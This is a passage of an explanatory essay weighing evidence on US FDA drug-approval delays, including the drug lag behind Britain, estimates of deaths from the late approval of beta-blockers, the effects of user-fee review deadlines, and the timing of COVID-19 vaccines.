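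The comparison is less convincing as evidence of the law's own effect. Britain's lead was clearest in drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system, while neither country was ahead in cancer drugs. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who could block heart drugs had believed there were already enough of them, and that the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. That matches Commissioner Schmidt's recollection of a badly run division. The same law governed cancer drugs, so the lag in heart drugs partly reflected how one office behaved.

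### Slow reviews and a lag that lasted

Launch dates combine the time a regulator takes to decide with the time a company takes to test its drug and apply. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the regulator's part. Its preliminary report of June 1979, which Wardell summarized in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, put the average time from application to approval at 34 months, while the legal standard was six. The final report, in 1980, found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States.

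The GAO thought that most causes of the delay called for better working practices at the FDA and in the drug companies, and it did not blame the delay mainly on the law. Measuring the delay in months also could not show whether the FDA had used the extra time to catch problems that faster regulators missed.

Kaitin and colleagues (1989), in *The drug lag*, repeated the British comparison for 1977 to 1987.

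| | 1962–71 (Wardell and Lasagna) | 1977–87 (Kaitin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **In both countries, Britain first** | 43 drugs, by 2.8 years on average | 114 drugs, by 5.1 years on average |
| **In both countries, US first** | 25 drugs, by 2.4 years on average | 41 drugs, by 2.4 years on average |
| **In Britain only** | 77 drugs | 70 drugs |
| **In the US only** | 21 drugs | 54 drugs |

Britain's average lead had nearly doubled. By type of drug, it ranged from 0.8 years for infection drugs to 5.1 years for lung drugs. Part of the increase is probably an artefact. Wardell and Lasagna could not record a lead longer than their ten-year window, and they counted a drug sold in Britain since 1965 as "Britain only" if it was still unavailable in the United States in 1971. If the FDA approved such a drug in 1978, it would have entered the later figures with a lead of 13 years. An agency can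 therefore look slower while it is clearing a backlog. Britain's advantage in exclusive drugs fell from nearly four to one to 1.3 to one, which would fit this explanation. However, Kaitin and colleagues found the same 1.9-year lag in 1978–82 and 1983–87, so the gap was not closing during the period they studied.

The average delay is also a poor guide to the delay for the most important drugs. David Dranove and David Meltzer found in 1994 that, since the 1950s, important drugs had moved from first patent to FDA approval faster than minor ones, which they attributed as much to companies as to the FDA. But Kaitin and colleagues reported that Americans waited longer than the British for both important and minor drugs.

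### Did the delay keep dangerous drugs out?

The usual defence of the lag is that it spared Americans drugs that turned out to be harmful. If so, Britain should have had to withdraw many more drugs than the United States. In *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States*, Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna (1984) counted 24 drugs that left either market between 1964 and 1983 while their safety was in question. Ten had been on sale in both countries, ten only in Britain and four only in the United States. Among drugs introduced after 1974, the United States had discontinued four and Britain three.

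According to CEI, Kaitin and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their later period. Safety withdrawals differed too little between the two countries to support the idea that delay protects the public from serious unforeseen side effects.

This is good evidence that Britain's faster approvals did not produce a series of recognized disasters. But withdrawals are a poor measure of harm, because thalidomide and a drug that injured a dozen people would each count as one withdrawal. The comparison also misses any harm that is as hard to trace to a drug as the heart attacks from Vioxx were.

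### Gieringer's calculation of lives lost

Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, wanted an estimate in lives instead of dollars. Peltzman had calculated that a two-year delay in the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have killed 13,000 Americans. Gieringer extended the idea to medicine as a whole.

He started with the fall in death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases in which drugs had plausibly helped. With advice from physicians and pharmacologists, he estimated how much of each fall was due to drugs introduced since 1950. By the end of the period, he estimated, these drugs were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Roughly three quarters of those deaths would have been from high blood pressure and stroke.

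He then assumed that if drugs arrive a year late, so do all their benefits. Progress in drugs had lowered the death rate by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year (50 ÷ 27 and 102 ÷ 27), or 3,700 to 7,600 lives in a country of about 200 million people. If every drug came a year late, each year would have the previous year's death rate, and that many more people would die. Over a decade, a constant one-year delay would cause 37,000 to 76,000 additional deaths.

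He then multiplied the lives lost from a year's delay by the length of the actual delay. Reported average approval times for important drugs ranged from 8 to 19 months after reforms in the early 1980s. For his lowest figure he left out tuberculosis, because the first drugs for it came before 1950, which reduced the estimate for a year's delay to 32,000 lives per decade. An eight-month delay then gives 21,000 lives per decade (32,000 × 8/12), and a 19-month delay gives 120,000 at the high end (76,000 × 19/12).

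To estimate what regulation had prevented, Gieringer listed the drug accidents reported anywhere in the world since 1950 that had killed or disabled about 100 people or more. Together they caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries. Three drugs caused most of these casualties: thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children, and clioquinol, a diarrhoea remedy that damaged the nerves of about 11,000 people in Japan. He calculated that the United States would have had 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries over the 30 years if it had suffered at the same rate as other developed countries. He credited the FDA with preventing more than that, 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. His lowest estimate of deaths from delay was still twice his highest estimate of deaths and injuries prevented.

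Gieringer acknowledged several weaknesses. His figures for each disease were "best guess" estimates. Most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when reviews were short, so he was projecting the harm of delaying future drugs from drugs that the FDA had hardly delayed. His clearest exception was beta-blockers, heart drugs that became available in the United States years later than in Britain.

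Gieringer also admitted that a drug's benefits do not always follow promptly from its approval. In the early 1960s only 12 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, although drugs for it had been on sale since the 1950s. The figure reached 45 percent or more after a public education campaign in the early 1970s. If the FDA had approved those drugs a year sooner, most of the patients would still have gone untreated until the campaign. This is a serious problem for the assumption that a year's delay loses a year's benefit, since blood pressure and stroke account for most of his total. Gieringer replied that the FDA was partly responsible for the slow uptake, because for many years it had approved the drugs only for severe cases.

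His comparison also uses two different baselines. He measured the benefit of regulation against what happened in other countries, which also had regulators, but he counted the whole length of the FDA's reviews as delay, as if the alternative were no review at all. The GAO's figures suggest that this affects the result less than it might. If foreign regulators were 6 to 18 months faster, the same calculation gives 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost to delay per decade.

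A larger difference is in how Gieringer found the victims. He inferred deaths from delay from national mortality statistics, which include victims nobody could identify, but for deaths from drugs he relied on disasters reported in the press and medical journals. He therefore left out the unidentified victims of approval, which is the reverse of the bias that critics see in the FDA. The omission could be large, since the higher estimate that David Graham gave the Senate for Vioxx alone is several times the worldwide total on Gieringer's list for three decades. If looser rules abroad had let in drugs that did similar harm, Gieringer's estimate of what the FDA prevented would not include it.

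Other omissions make Gieringer's estimate understate the harm from regulation. He counted only deaths, so he left out the disability that a drug could prevent by preventing strokes. He also left out cancer treatment and drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much. His calculation makes it plausible that delaying every new drug by a year would cause thousands of deaths a year. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the FDA's reviews caused more deaths than they prevented.

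Peltzman wanted Congress to repeal the 1962 amendments, and Gieringer wanted warning labels in place of compulsory approval. Danzon and Keuffel accept that regulation delayed drugs and made them costlier, but they still see a strong case for an agency that sets minimum standards. They argue that the case has grown stronger since 1962 because doctors now have far more drugs to keep track of, many patients take several at once, and insured patients have less reason to avoid paying for useless drugs.

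### The lag changes direction

Despite its headline, the trade newsletter item *Drug approval faster in United Kingdom* (1997) reported the FDA's conclusion that the agency approved drugs faster than the regulators of the other large markets. The FDA had studied 214 drugs that entered the world market between 1990 and 1994. Britain had approved 29 drugs that the United States had not, but the report discounted them as of no major public health interest to Americans, much as Simmons had done in 1973.

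Independent researchers confirmed the change. Grabowski and Wang, in *The Quantity And Quality Of Worldwide New Drug Introductions, 1982–2003*, found that the United States had become the leading country for first launches of new drugs. In 2014, Danzon and Keuffel concluded that since the 1990s the United States had no longer lagged behind the main European markets in the number or timing of major new drugs, and might be ahead on both.

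Faster American reviews, funded by company fees since the early 1990s, helped shrink the drug lag. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan also agreed on much of the evidence they would require, so companies could largely prepare one application for all three. Danzon and Keuffel attribute most of the remaining differences between the United States and Europe to prices. Many European governments limit what a company may charge, and some base those limits on prices in neighbouring countries. A company that launches early in a low-price country may have to accept a lower price in a high-price one, so it delays the launch in the low-price country. Japan has long lags despite high launch prices because its regulator requires some trials on Japanese patients.

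European patients may therefore wait for a drug that their regulator has already approved. The older studies recorded when a drug went on sale but not always why it was late, so American patients could also have waited for some of those drugs after the FDA had approved them. Comparisons between countries also cannot detect a delay that the countries share. In the 1990s, when the American lag had gone, a typical drug still took 90 months to get from its first trial in people to FDA approval, compared with 99 months in the 1980s.

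## Counting the deaths from the late approval of beta-blockers

Beta-blockers are the critics' favourite example of a deadly delay. These drugs block adrenaline's effect on the heart, so it beats more slowly and with less force. Doctors first used them for irregular heartbeats, chest pain and high blood pressure. Trials later showed that some also prevent deaths among people who have had a heart attack. The FDA first approved a beta-blocker for that purpose in November 1981. Estimates of how many Americans died because of the delay range from about 4,000 to 119,000.

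Gieringer's estimate for medicine as a whole depended on dozens of judgments about different diseases. The beta-blocker estimates concern one use of one kind of drug, so it is easier to see where the numbers come from.

### From propranolol to timolol

Propranolol went on sale in Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it in November 1967, but only for a few uses, and did not add high blood pressure until May 1976, seven years after Britain did. These dates come from *A Close Inspection of the 'Calm Look'* (Wardell, 1978), a reply to an article by the FDA's commissioner. By the end of 1976, ten beta-blockers had reached the British market and one had since left it, while the United States still had only propranolol.

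Approval came late partly because FDA officials suspected that several beta-blockers might cause tumours and told companies to carry out long-term animal studies first. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* calls this a moratorium on approvals.

Meanwhile, researchers abroad were giving beta-blockers to people who had survived a heart attack. In 1974, researchers reported fewer sudden deaths in a trial of one called alprenolol. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (September 1975) described a much larger trial, with 3,038 patients who began treatment one to four weeks after their attack. Fewer patients died on practolol than in the comparison group. The researchers had planned to enrol 4,000 but stopped early because practolol was found to cause serious damage to the eyes, the skin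 and the lining of the abdomen.

A Norwegian trial of timolol, reported in the spring of 1981, persuaded the FDA. It tested the drug on 1,884 patients, starting 7 to 28 days after a heart attack, and deaths were 39.4 percent lower than on a placebo, according to *Beta Blocker Use After Acute Myocardial Infarction in the Patient with Normal Systolic Function*. The same year, the US National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute halted its trial of propranolol early because the drug was preventing so many deaths. The FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors in November, seven months after the Norwegian results appeared.

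### Lives per year, multiplied by years of delay

Each estimate of the death toll multiplies the number of lives the drug would save in a year by the number of years patients waited. Gieringer used the FDA's forecast that timolol would save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year, and he measured the delay from two starting dates. Counting from the publication of the Norwegian trial, the delay was seven months, which implies about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths (6,500 × 7/12 and 10,000 × 7/12). Counting from the first trial evidence in 1974, it was seven years, which implies 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

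Both calculations use the same drug and the same yearly benefit, but the second total is twelve times the first. Gieringer observed that the larger total was several times the death toll of thalidomide and all the other major drug disasters. The smaller total roughly equals the 5,100 deaths on his worldwide list of those disasters.

Higher estimates also use a higher yearly figure. The Cato Institute's *Food and Drug Administration*, a chapter in a handbook for Congress, attributes an estimate of 119,000 deaths to Louis Lasagna, Wardell's co-author, and mentions a seven-year delay without showing the calculation. That total equals exactly 17,000 deaths a year for seven years, which matches the yearly figure in the Competitive Enterprise Institute article. According to that article, the FDA said its first approval might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The article concludes from this that as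 many as 100,000 people may have died waiting.

| Estimate | Delay | Lives per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gieringer, from the timolol trial** | 7 months | 6,500–10,000 | 4,000–5,800 |
| **Gieringer, from the first evidence** | 7 years | 6,500–10,000 | 45,000–70,000 |
| **Competitive Enterprise Institute** | About 6 years (implied) | Up to 17,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| **Lasagna** | 7 years | 17,000 (implied) | 119,000 |

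The *Wall Street Journal* had printed the figure of 100,000 much earlier, in an editorial of 2 November 1981 headed "100,000 Killed". If 10,000 people died each year because of the delay, it would have had to last ten years to reach that total, starting in 1971, before any of the trials that Wardell cites. At 17,000 deaths a year, it would have had to last about six years, starting around the time of the practolol trial.

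Daniel Henninger, who wrote most of the newspaper's editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, later wrote in *Drug Lag* that the delay lasted from 1967 to 1976. He put the benefit at 10,000 lives a year or more, which comes to about 90,000 over the nine years. CEI used the same dates in 1990. The dates do not fit the charge, because in 1967 nobody had yet run the trials in heart attack survivors, and the FDA's 1976 approval of propranolol was for high blood pressure. If the delay concerns second heart attacks, it ended in 1981.

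The figure of 17,000 lives a year also looks too high. Time's *Hope after heart attacks* reported that about 350,000 Americans survived a heart attack each year and that about 10 percent of them, or 35,000, died within a year. Saving 6,500 to 10,000 lives would mean preventing 19 to 29 percent of those deaths. Saving 17,000 would mean preventing nearly half, which is more than timolol achieved among the fairly stable patients in the Norwegian trial. Some of the lives could have been saved after the first year, since the benefit kept growing for about 30 months, but the lower range has better support. An official at the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute said that regular use of propranolol could save "at least 6,500 lives" a year.

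Even the lower range assumes that doctors would give the drug to every patient who stood to benefit. New treatments seldom spread that fast, as the slow uptake of blood pressure drugs showed.

### Whether the evidence of 1974 justified approval

The yearly figures are based on what people knew in 1981. Anyone who applies them to the years since 1974 must assume that a sensible regulator would have approved a beta-blocker for heart attack survivors on the evidence available in 1974.

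Some specialists did find that evidence convincing. Wardell counted three trials in which alprenolol or practolol cut deaths by about 40 percent in the first year or two after patients left hospital. He quoted a leading cardiologist, John Ross, who wrote in 1976 that doctors should seriously consider propranolol for everyone whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart. Ross limited his advice to that group because almost all the reduction in deaths in the practolol trial occurred among those patients.

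Other trials were discouraging. *Practolol in acute myocardial infarction* (Barber, Boyle and colleagues, 1976) found no overall reduction in deaths among 298 patients who had just had a heart attack, some of whom received the drug, though patients with a fast heartbeat did better. Among 484 patients with coronary heart disease, two years of treatment did not significantly reduce heart attacks or sudden deaths. As late as 1980, *Randomised trial comparing propranolol with atenolol in immediate treatment of suspected myocardial infarction* (Wilcox, Roland and colleagues, 1980) found no significant difference in deaths after one year between two beta-blockers and a placebo.

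These trials were small enough to miss a real benefit. Wilcox and colleagues also started treatment as soon as patients reached the coronary care unit, instead of waiting until they had stabilized, and many patients dropped out. But a regulator in the 1970s could not have known which trials would prove right. The Norwegian researchers, who were outside the FDA's authority, still gave some of their patients a placebo several years after the practolol results came out, so they evidently thought the question was open.

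September 1975 is therefore a more defensible starting date than 1974, since the practolol trial was the first large one. Counting from then gives 40,000 to 62,000 deaths by November 1981. But that figure still depends on practolol, which doctors soon stopped prescribing for long-term use.

### The drug behind the 10,000 lives

Wardell wrote in 1978 that proper use of practolol "could now be saving 10,000 lives each year" in the United States. By then Britain had restricted the drug to hospital injections. Gieringer's list of drug disasters includes about 1,000 injury claims from practolol in Britain, around 100 of them for severe injuries.

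Wardell thought that doctors could now make the side effects trivial compared with the benefit. If his estimate was right, the benefit would outweigh the harm even without that improvement, since 1,000 injuries over six years is far fewer than the 10,000 deaths a year he thought the drug could prevent. But his estimate required patients to take practolol for months or years, and the injuries had come from such long-term use. The researchers who ran the trial recommended a different beta-blocker. Alprenolol was a better candidate for Wardell's argument, which he also made for that drug, because it didn't have the toxicity problem. Neither practolol nor alprenolol was available in the United States, even for research.

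The practolol researchers believed their results came from blocking adrenaline, so other beta-blockers should work too. They were right about timolol and propranolol. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*, a review of the later trials, describes others that did less well. Sotalol, tested on 1,456 patients, reduced repeat heart attacks by 41 percent but did not significantly reduce deaths. Oxprenolol made no significant difference to deaths in a trial of 1,103 patients. It helped those who started within four months of their heart attack, but those who started more than a year afterwards had worse survival than patients on a placebo. In another trial, of 1,741 patients, slightly more people died on oxprenolol, though chance could explain the difference.

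Had the FDA approved the whole class in 1975 based on the evidence for practolol, doctors would have had no good way to tell which drugs worked. The number of lives saved would have depended on which one they chose. Propranolol, which was already in American pharmacies, would have been a good choice.

### Doctors could already prescribe propranolol

Once the FDA approves a drug for one purpose, American doctors may prescribe it for others. Gieringer acknowledged in a footnote that nothing prevented them from giving propranolol to heart attack survivors. The footnote also cites the *Wall Street Journal* editorial and a reply by Arthur Hayes, then the FDA's commissioner, which the newspaper printed on 18 November 1981.

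Gieringer answered that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose. The FDA's rules added to this reluctance by barring companies from mentioning such uses in their labelling or advertising. But doctors also had a medical reason to hesitate, because, as Wardell admitted, nobody had completed a study of propranolol for this purpose. The National Institutes of Health were spending $25 million on one, and he did not expect results before 1982.

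None of the estimates subtracts the patients who were already taking propranolol. Some doctors may have followed Ross's advice, and some heart attack survivors would have been taking the drug for chest pain or high blood pressure anyway. Subtracting these patients can only lower the estimated number of deaths from delay, but by how much is unknown.

### Kennedy's defence of the animal studies

Donald Kennedy, FDA commissioner from April 1977 to June 1979 according to an FDA interview, defended the demand for cancer studies in the article Wardell was answering. In the passage CEI quotes, he said that certain beta-blockers now appeared to be potential causes of tumours. He argued that because a great many patients would take these drugs for a long time, the FDA had spared Americans "a potentially dangerous kind of exposure".

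According to Wardell, Kennedy also cited practolol as an example of what strict regulation had prevented. The FDA's caution helped keep practolol away from Americans. But the long-term animal cancer studies it required are designed to detect tumours, and practolol injured people in other ways, so the requirement protected Americans partly by luck.

The cancer argument is much weaker for heart attack survivors than for other patients. If a beta-blocker saves 6,500 of 350,000 survivors a year, it saves about 19 in every 1,000. A year of treatment would have to cause fatal cancers at the same rate to cancel that benefit. Someone with slightly raised blood pressure has less to gain and might take the drug for decades, so a much smaller risk of cancer would matter, and Kennedy's argument makes sense for that patient. In the quoted passage, however, he did not estimate the risk of cancer in people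 or compare it with the deaths the drugs might prevent.

### What remains of the charge

The seven months in 1981 are the best-supported part of the charge. By then there was good evidence that timolol worked, and each month of waiting led to 540 to 830 avoidable deaths if all suitable patients would have taken it. The real loss was probably smaller, because uptake would have been slow and doctors could already prescribe propranolol. Some of the wait was also unavoidable, since someone had to check the data.

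More seriously, the FDA's policy may have delayed the research itself. Wardell complained that the agency and American companies had spent about seven years re-examining propranolol for chest pain and high blood pressure, while researchers elsewhere moved on to preventing second heart attacks. In a 1980 letter that the Cato Institute has put online, Edward Freis, who tested blood pressure drugs for the Veterans Administration, said that propranolol's maker had put off testing it for high blood pressure because the company did not expect the FDA to approve it.

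If the same caution also postponed trials in heart attack survivors, each year of delay could have caused 6,500 to 10,000 deaths. The total could be in the tens of thousands, but none of the estimates shows how much sooner the trials would have taken place under a different policy. The Norwegian trial's results also did not come out until 1981, even though the FDA had not delayed it.

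## What happened when drug reviews became faster

Every estimate of deaths from delay depends on a guess about what a faster FDA would have done. In 1992 Congress made the agency faster, and researchers have since tried to measure whether patients gained more from getting drugs sooner than they lost from hasty approvals.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies that applied for approval and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, as CTV News explained, the agency had to decide on 90 percent of applications within 12 months, or within six months for "priority" drugs, which were especially novel or might save lives. A refusal counted as a decision. In 1997 Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months.

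The FDA had usually missed the 1962 law's 180-day limit without penalty. Now it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it was late. In 2012, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues pointed out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that anyone can see a missed deadline and the punishment follows quickly, whereas the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain, hard to measure and may take years to appear. This is nearly the reverse of the situation the Friedmans described. The victims of delay were still anonymous, but Congress had made delay easy to count and attached a financial penalty to it.

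Fees alone would probably not have made reviews faster. Congress introduced similar fees for generic drugs in 2012, but by 2015 the median time to approve one had risen from 32 months to 42, according to Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*. He suggests that the 1992 law worked because companies, patients and the agency all gained from it, whereas a quick generic approval takes money from whoever is already selling the drug. Generic approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 only after 2017, when a new commissioner and a new law gave priority to drugs with few competitors.

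### Sales converted into life-years

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) reached the most favourable verdict on the 1992 law in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

According to NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, the researchers used sales figures for each drug and the dates when drugs were approved or left the market. They did not use medical records. From sales, they estimated how much companies earned above their costs and how much the drugs were worth to patients above the price. Both gains begin sooner when a drug arrives sooner. The results are ranges because the patients' share depends on how much power a company with a patent has over its price, which the researchers had to assume.

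They then converted the dollars into life-years at a rate that works out to $100,000 per life-year ($18 billion ÷ 180,000 and $31 billion ÷ 310,000). The same rate can be applied to each part of the gain.

| Who gained | Gain in dollars | Life-years at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug companies** | $11–13 billion | 110,000–130,000 |
| **Patients** | $5–19 billion | 50,000–190,000 |
| **Both together** | $18–31 billion | 180,000–310,000 |

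The life-years "saved" are therefore a sum of money converted into years of life. Nobody counted patients who lived longer, and the same method would credit a best-selling baldness remedy with saving life-years. Company profits make up more than a third of the high estimate and most of the low one. One argument for including profits is that they pay for future research, but they are not health gains. If only patients' gains are counted, the low estimate is 50,000 life-years, slightly below the upper bound on life-years lost.

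That upper bound could overstate the harm from faster reviews, because it includes harm from withdrawn drugs that a slower FDA might also have approved. But it also leaves out some harm, because it covers only drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons, not those that injured people and stayed on sale with a stronger warning. Senator Nelson's objection to Peltzman's use of sales figures applies to this method too.

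A published version followed in 2008. Mulligan summarizes its finding as a significant gain for patients and companies with minimal loss of safety, and says the study influenced later deregulation efforts, including some in the first Trump administration, where Philipson was a senior White House economist. The study makes a net gain likely, but the size of that gain is much less certain than the two headline figures suggest.

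### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its review deadline as at other times. CTV News reported that drugs approved in that window were four to five times as likely to need a serious safety warning later or to leave the market. Vioxx was approved in that window, as were Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn over liver damage, and Baycol, a cholesterol drug withdrawn over muscle damage.

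The FDA published its own figures within days. These also showed more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if it had doubts about safety. The Harvard researchers rechecked their data and stood by their result.

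Carpenter returned to the question in the 2012 paper, with Chattopadhyay and others and more years of data. They first examined when the FDA had approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the rate of approval in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth. It was still high in the seventh month, then fell in the eighth to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the law. When Congress moved the deadline for ordinary drugs from 12 months to ten, the peak moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

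They then compared what happened after approval to 337 drugs that the FDA had reviewed under the deadlines. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for the rest, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, were 3.3 times as high. The FDA and companies also issued more safety alerts about the drugs approved just before the deadline. The 2008 analysis had found that companies were significantly more likely to stop selling some dosage form of these drugs, but in the larger sample that difference could have been due to chance.

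Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.5 and 32 for withdrawals, and between 1.2 and 8.7 for black-box warnings. Both ranges are above 1, so they exclude "no difference", but saying that deadlines make withdrawal seven times as likely would be far too precise.

An alternative explanation is that easy applications are approved early and doubtful ones take until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and its priority status, and got similar results when they matched similar drugs with each other. They acknowledge that no study of this kind can rule out other differences. The alternative explanation is less plausible, though, because the comparison group also included drugs that had missed the deadline, and those should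 have been the most doubtful.

Some researchers suspect that deadlines cause harm by rushing the last weeks of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels at the end. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. This explanation fits some harms better than others. The first trial to find more heart attacks on Vioxx reached the FDA a year after approval, so two more months of review would not have revealed that result, though they might have produced a more cautious label.

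### Why both findings can be true

Philipson and Carpenter, who are often cited on opposite sides, compared different things. Philipson and colleagues compared how patients fared under the 1992 law and under the slower system before it. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs within the new system, some approved just before a deadline and some not. If every drug arrives a year sooner, patients as a whole can still be better off even if a few drugs approved in a rush do more harm than they should. Carpenter and colleagues themselves write that the net benefits "may still have been positive".

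Philipson's upper bound already includes the harm from rushed drugs that companies withdrew before the study ended. The studies can conflict only if that bound is far too low, and one result in the 2012 paper suggests it might be. Each safety withdrawal was associated with about 29,700 additional reports of patients who had died after taking a drug. If the drugs caused all of those deaths, patients would have lost more than 56,000 life-years from two such withdrawals, even at only one year per patient. But the reports record what doctors and companies suspected, many real cases are never reported to the FDA, and Carpenter and colleagues decline to treat the figure as a measure of harm.

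The fees can also be separated from the deadlines, so reformers can seek the gains that Philipson measured without accepting all the errors that Carpenter found. The fees pay for extra reviewers, who shorten a review without taking time away from anyone, whereas a deadline with a penalty can force a decision before the file is ready. The FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in 2008, and the 2012 renewal of the law delayed the start of the ten-month clock for new drugs by 60 days.

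### The wait for a COVID-19 vaccine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the victims of delay were visible. Newspapers printed the number of deaths each day, and everyone knew which products might prevent them. Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had a batch ready for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. More than 300,000 Americans died of the disease in those eleven months.

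This was still much faster than ordinary approval, because a 2004 law, passed with bioterrorism in mind, lets the FDA authorize an unapproved product in an emergency. According to *The Death Toll of Delay* (2021), the economist Alex Tabarrok, a longtime critic of the agency, estimated that this flexibility saved about 100,000 lives.

Officials reviewing COVID-19 vaccines were under pressure to be both careful and fast. *COVID-19 vaccines*, a history of the vaccines, recounts that in June 2020 two physicians at the University of Pennsylvania warned that President Trump might push out an inadequately tested vaccine before the November election. After the election, Trump attacked the FDA for not having authorized a vaccine before the vote, and Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine before the United States did. Fortune (2020) reported that the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, defended a careful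 and open review as the way to keep public trust. Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University who would later run the agency, complained that its staff had taken four days off for Thanksgiving. In remarks quoted by Future of Capitalism (2020), he called the review "Operation Turtle Speed", after Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme.

The economist Garett Jones later claimed that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. The journalist Brendan Borrell, who had written a book about the vaccine race, responded in *The Atlantic*. The dispute depends on the timeline, which Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) quotes from Borrell's article. Pfizer had planned to consider applying once 32 people in its trial had caught COVID-19. It waited until 94 had, announced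 the results on 9 November, and then took another 11 days to collect the safety data the FDA had asked for in October.

Jones assumed a delay of six to eight weeks. In the passage reprinted by Hot Air, Borrell argued that the real delay was two or three weeks at most. The FDA was judging a new kind of vaccine against a new disease, and he could not see how it could have cut the review itself by more than about a week, which was roughly Britain's lead. Pfizer also had few doses to ship, so an earlier start would mainly have helped the 1.4 million elderly people in nursing homes, about 5,000 of whom were dying of COVID-19 each week in early December. At that rate, 10,000 to 15,000 would have died in two or three weeks, and the vaccine could not have prevented all of those deaths. Everyone further down the queue might also have been vaccinated somewhat sooner, but Borrell's dates make Jones's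 figure of 100,000 very hard to defend.

Even his lower figure is a large number of deaths for a delay of two or three weeks. Borrell also pointed to an option between approving the vaccine and waiting, letting doctors prescribe it to nursing-home residents while the trials continued.

### A trillion dollars for half a year

Mulligan put a price on a longer delay. He assumed that a vaccine arrives six months late and calculated the cost in two ways.

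The simpler calculation counts only deaths. About 250,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 in six months, and a vaccine would prevent 90 percent of those deaths. Mulligan valued each prevented death at $2.1 million, well below the usual $10 million or so, because most victims were old or ill and had few years left. The total is $0.47 trillion (250,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million).

While people wait for a vaccine, they avoid infection by staying at home. This reduces deaths but has costs, which Mulligan's second calculation adds. He had estimated that closing all non-essential activity for six months costs $4.3 trillion and cuts private production by about 25 percent. If a vaccine raised production by 5 percent, it would save about a fifth of that cost, or $0.85 trillion. Halving the number of deaths would add $0.26 trillion, for a total of $1.11 trillion. With other assumptions, the total ranges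 from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

Mulligan assumed a six-month delay for convenience and invites readers to rescale the result. With Borrell's two to three weeks, $1.11 trillion becomes roughly $85 billion to $130 billion. Even that is probably too high, because rescaling assumes every later dose would also have arrived two or three weeks sooner, and factories could not have delivered doses that quickly. A six-month delay only makes sense if the alternative was to sell the vaccine before the large trials had shown it worked. Some critics would have accepted that, but nobody knows how many people would have taken the vaccine at that stage.

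Mulligan's more original point is that while people wait for a vaccine, they use substitutes that don't have to pass the FDA's tests. Schools, for example, closed without a trial to show that closing them was safe or effective. In one study he cites, pupils' mathematics results fell much less where schools offered full in-person teaching. A fifth of adults skipped or postponed medical appointments for serious problems. He sees the same pattern in painkillers. When a harder-to-abuse version of OxyContin replaced the original in 2010, many users moved to heroin and illegal fentanyl, which killed far more people than the change could have saved. A regulator that compares a drug with nothing, or with the best existing treatment, may be using the wrong comparison if patients turn to something worse.

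The FDA was responsible for only part of this. Most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day Moderna first injected a volunteer, so no change in approval rules could have kept them open that spring. The argument for blaming the FDA is stronger for later closures, because many districts tied reopening to the vaccination of teachers, though Mulligan concedes that one could blame the districts instead.

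### Six cases of blood clots

In April 2021 the FDA had to make the opposite kind of decision, about a vaccine already in use. Six women between 18 and 48 had developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain, together with a low platelet count, after taking Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. One had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so there was less than one known case per million doses. On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause so that they could look for further cases and warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

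They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then they knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal, among nearly 8 million doses. The search had more than doubled the number of known cases, so the pause did produce information. In May 2022, with 60 cases and nine deaths on record, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another.

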